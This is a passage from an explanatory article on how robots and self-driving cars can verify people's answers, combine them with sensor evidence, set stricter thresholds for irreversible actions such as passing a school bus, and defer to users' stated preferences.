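A robot can check an answer by asking again in different words. The question in Austin covered both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, so a "No" could deny either. The car could have followed up with "Are the red lights flashing?" and "Are the stop arms folded in?" For an active bus, the right answers are "yes" and "no", so someone who clicks "No" to everything would contradict themselves. Rewording helps less when the person can't see the bus clearly, and someone with a false belief will probably repeat it, as Rosenthal and colleagues assumed in their model of office workers.

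**Reading the answer back.** The car could reply, "You said the signals are off, but I detect flashing red lights. Shall I pass the bus?" This tells the agent what the car will do and gives them a reason to look again. It also reveals what the car detected, which may sway them, so if they now say "Yes, they're on", the car should not count this as independent support for its detection. The car should read back only answers that conflict with what it detected, because people who have to confirm every answer will soon do so without thinking. In the example with 10,000 situations, the agent contradicts the car in 7.7% of them, so this would add little work.

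A robot could also look for the reason behind a mistaken answer. *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (2026) describes a robot that estimates where a person believes objects are and compares this with its own record. If an object is too far from any place where the person seems to expect one of its kind, the robot assumes the person is unaware of it. A language model then selects the objects relevant to the person's current activity, and the robot tells the person about them. The same comparison could help when someone wrongly says that a cup is in the kitchen because they left before a colleague moved it. The method assumes that the robot's record is correct, so a robot with an outdated map would wrongly correct people.

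**Requiring more evidence.** Designers can set a stricter standard for irreversible actions. If a mistake is K times as bad as waiting unnecessarily, the robot should act only when the probability of a mistake is below 1/(1 + K). That threshold is 50% if the two are equally bad, about 2% if a mistake is 50 times as bad, and 0.1% for the bus. When nobody can estimate K that precisely, a simpler rule is to let a single answer make the robot more cautious but never less. One agent could then stop a moving car, but could not alone tell a car to proceed when it has classified the vehicle ahead as an active school bus.

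Under this rule, a car that mistakes a parked bus with a stop sign painted on it for an active one could wait for a very long time. There has to be some way to release it, such as confirmation from a person on the street.

### Experiments on combining answers with sensor data

*Spatial Language Likelihood Grounding Network for Bayesian Fusion of Human-Robot Observations* (2025) tested a robot that used people's descriptions to search for a target. The robot turned each description into probabilities for places on a map and combined these with its sensor measurements using Bayes' rule. It found the target more often with both sources than with either alone, at every limit on the number of search steps. In short searches, human descriptions alone worked nearly as well as both sources together and better than the robot's sensors alone.

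The paper attributes the gain partly to measurements that narrowed down vaguely described areas. This is encouraging for robots that receive answers like "it's over there", but it is weaker evidence that measurements can correct answers that are clear and false. A vague answer spreads the probability over many places, and a few measurements can correct it, but a clear false answer moves the probability away from the right place, so the robot may need much more evidence to recover.

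Combining evidence can also work better than choosing one answer. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) shows this with an artificial classification task in which the machine sees one feature and the human expert sees another. Even a perfect rule for choosing between their answers makes errors, because sometimes neither has enough information. A system that uses both features can classify every case correctly.

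Suppose a car can detect only whether the bus's lights are flashing, and an agent can detect only whether the stop arms are out. All four combinations are equally common, and both the car and the agent assume that the signal they can't detect is off. Each describes the bus correctly half the time, and a referee who always picks the better description would be right in three-quarters of cases. The referee fails when both signals are on, because both descriptions are incomplete. If the car and the agent reported what they detected instead of their conclusions, they would get every case right. A robot that has evidence of its own to add should therefore ask "Are the stop arms out?" rather than "Can I go?" However, the artificial task involved no real people or robots, and real observations rarely complement each other so neatly.

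### When to defer to the person

A robot that overrules people can defeat the purpose of asking. It often asks because the situation is unfamiliar, which is also when its confidence is least reliable. The car in the new city would be wrong in 93% of its disagreements with the agent. If it always overrode the agent, the agent could never correct the errors that matter most. Helpers who notice that the robot ignores them may also stop answering carefully.

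Deferring makes even more sense when the question is about what the user wants, because a robot's belief that someone wants the blue mug is only a prediction about that person. If the robot is 97% sure and the user, who answers such questions wrongly only 0.5% of the time, says "No", the probability that they want the blue mug falls to 14%, so the robot should bring a different one. It can check whether the user made a mistake, but it should not argue with the choice.

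A user can still overlook a fact that their request depends on. Someone who asks the robot to put the metal bowl in the microwave may want that bowl but not have thought about the metal. The robot should accept their word about which bowl they meant but check whether it is safe to microwave.

A robot has most reason to check an answer when the answer is about a fact, the robot has good evidence against it, and a mistake would harm people who had no say in the decision. All three conditions may have applied in Austin, though the strength of the car's evidence depends on what it had detected. The car had already stopped, so checking would have done little more than delay it. A car stuck across a junction might have to act on weaker evidence, because waiting there is also dangerous.

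Checking answers can also lower the guaranteed success rate. Suppose a robot asks 100 questions and gets five wrong answers. A check stops four of these but also rejects three of the 95 right answers, and in all seven cases the robot stops without finishing its task. With a miss rate of 10% and an ask rate of 30%, the check lowers the limit on wrong actions from 11.5% to 10.3% and the guaranteed success rate from 88.5% to 87.6%. That trade is worthwhile for a car beside a school bus, but probably not for a robot that sorts toys. If a second helper can settle the seven disputed cases, the robot may not lose any success, provided that this helper isn't looking at the same bad picture.
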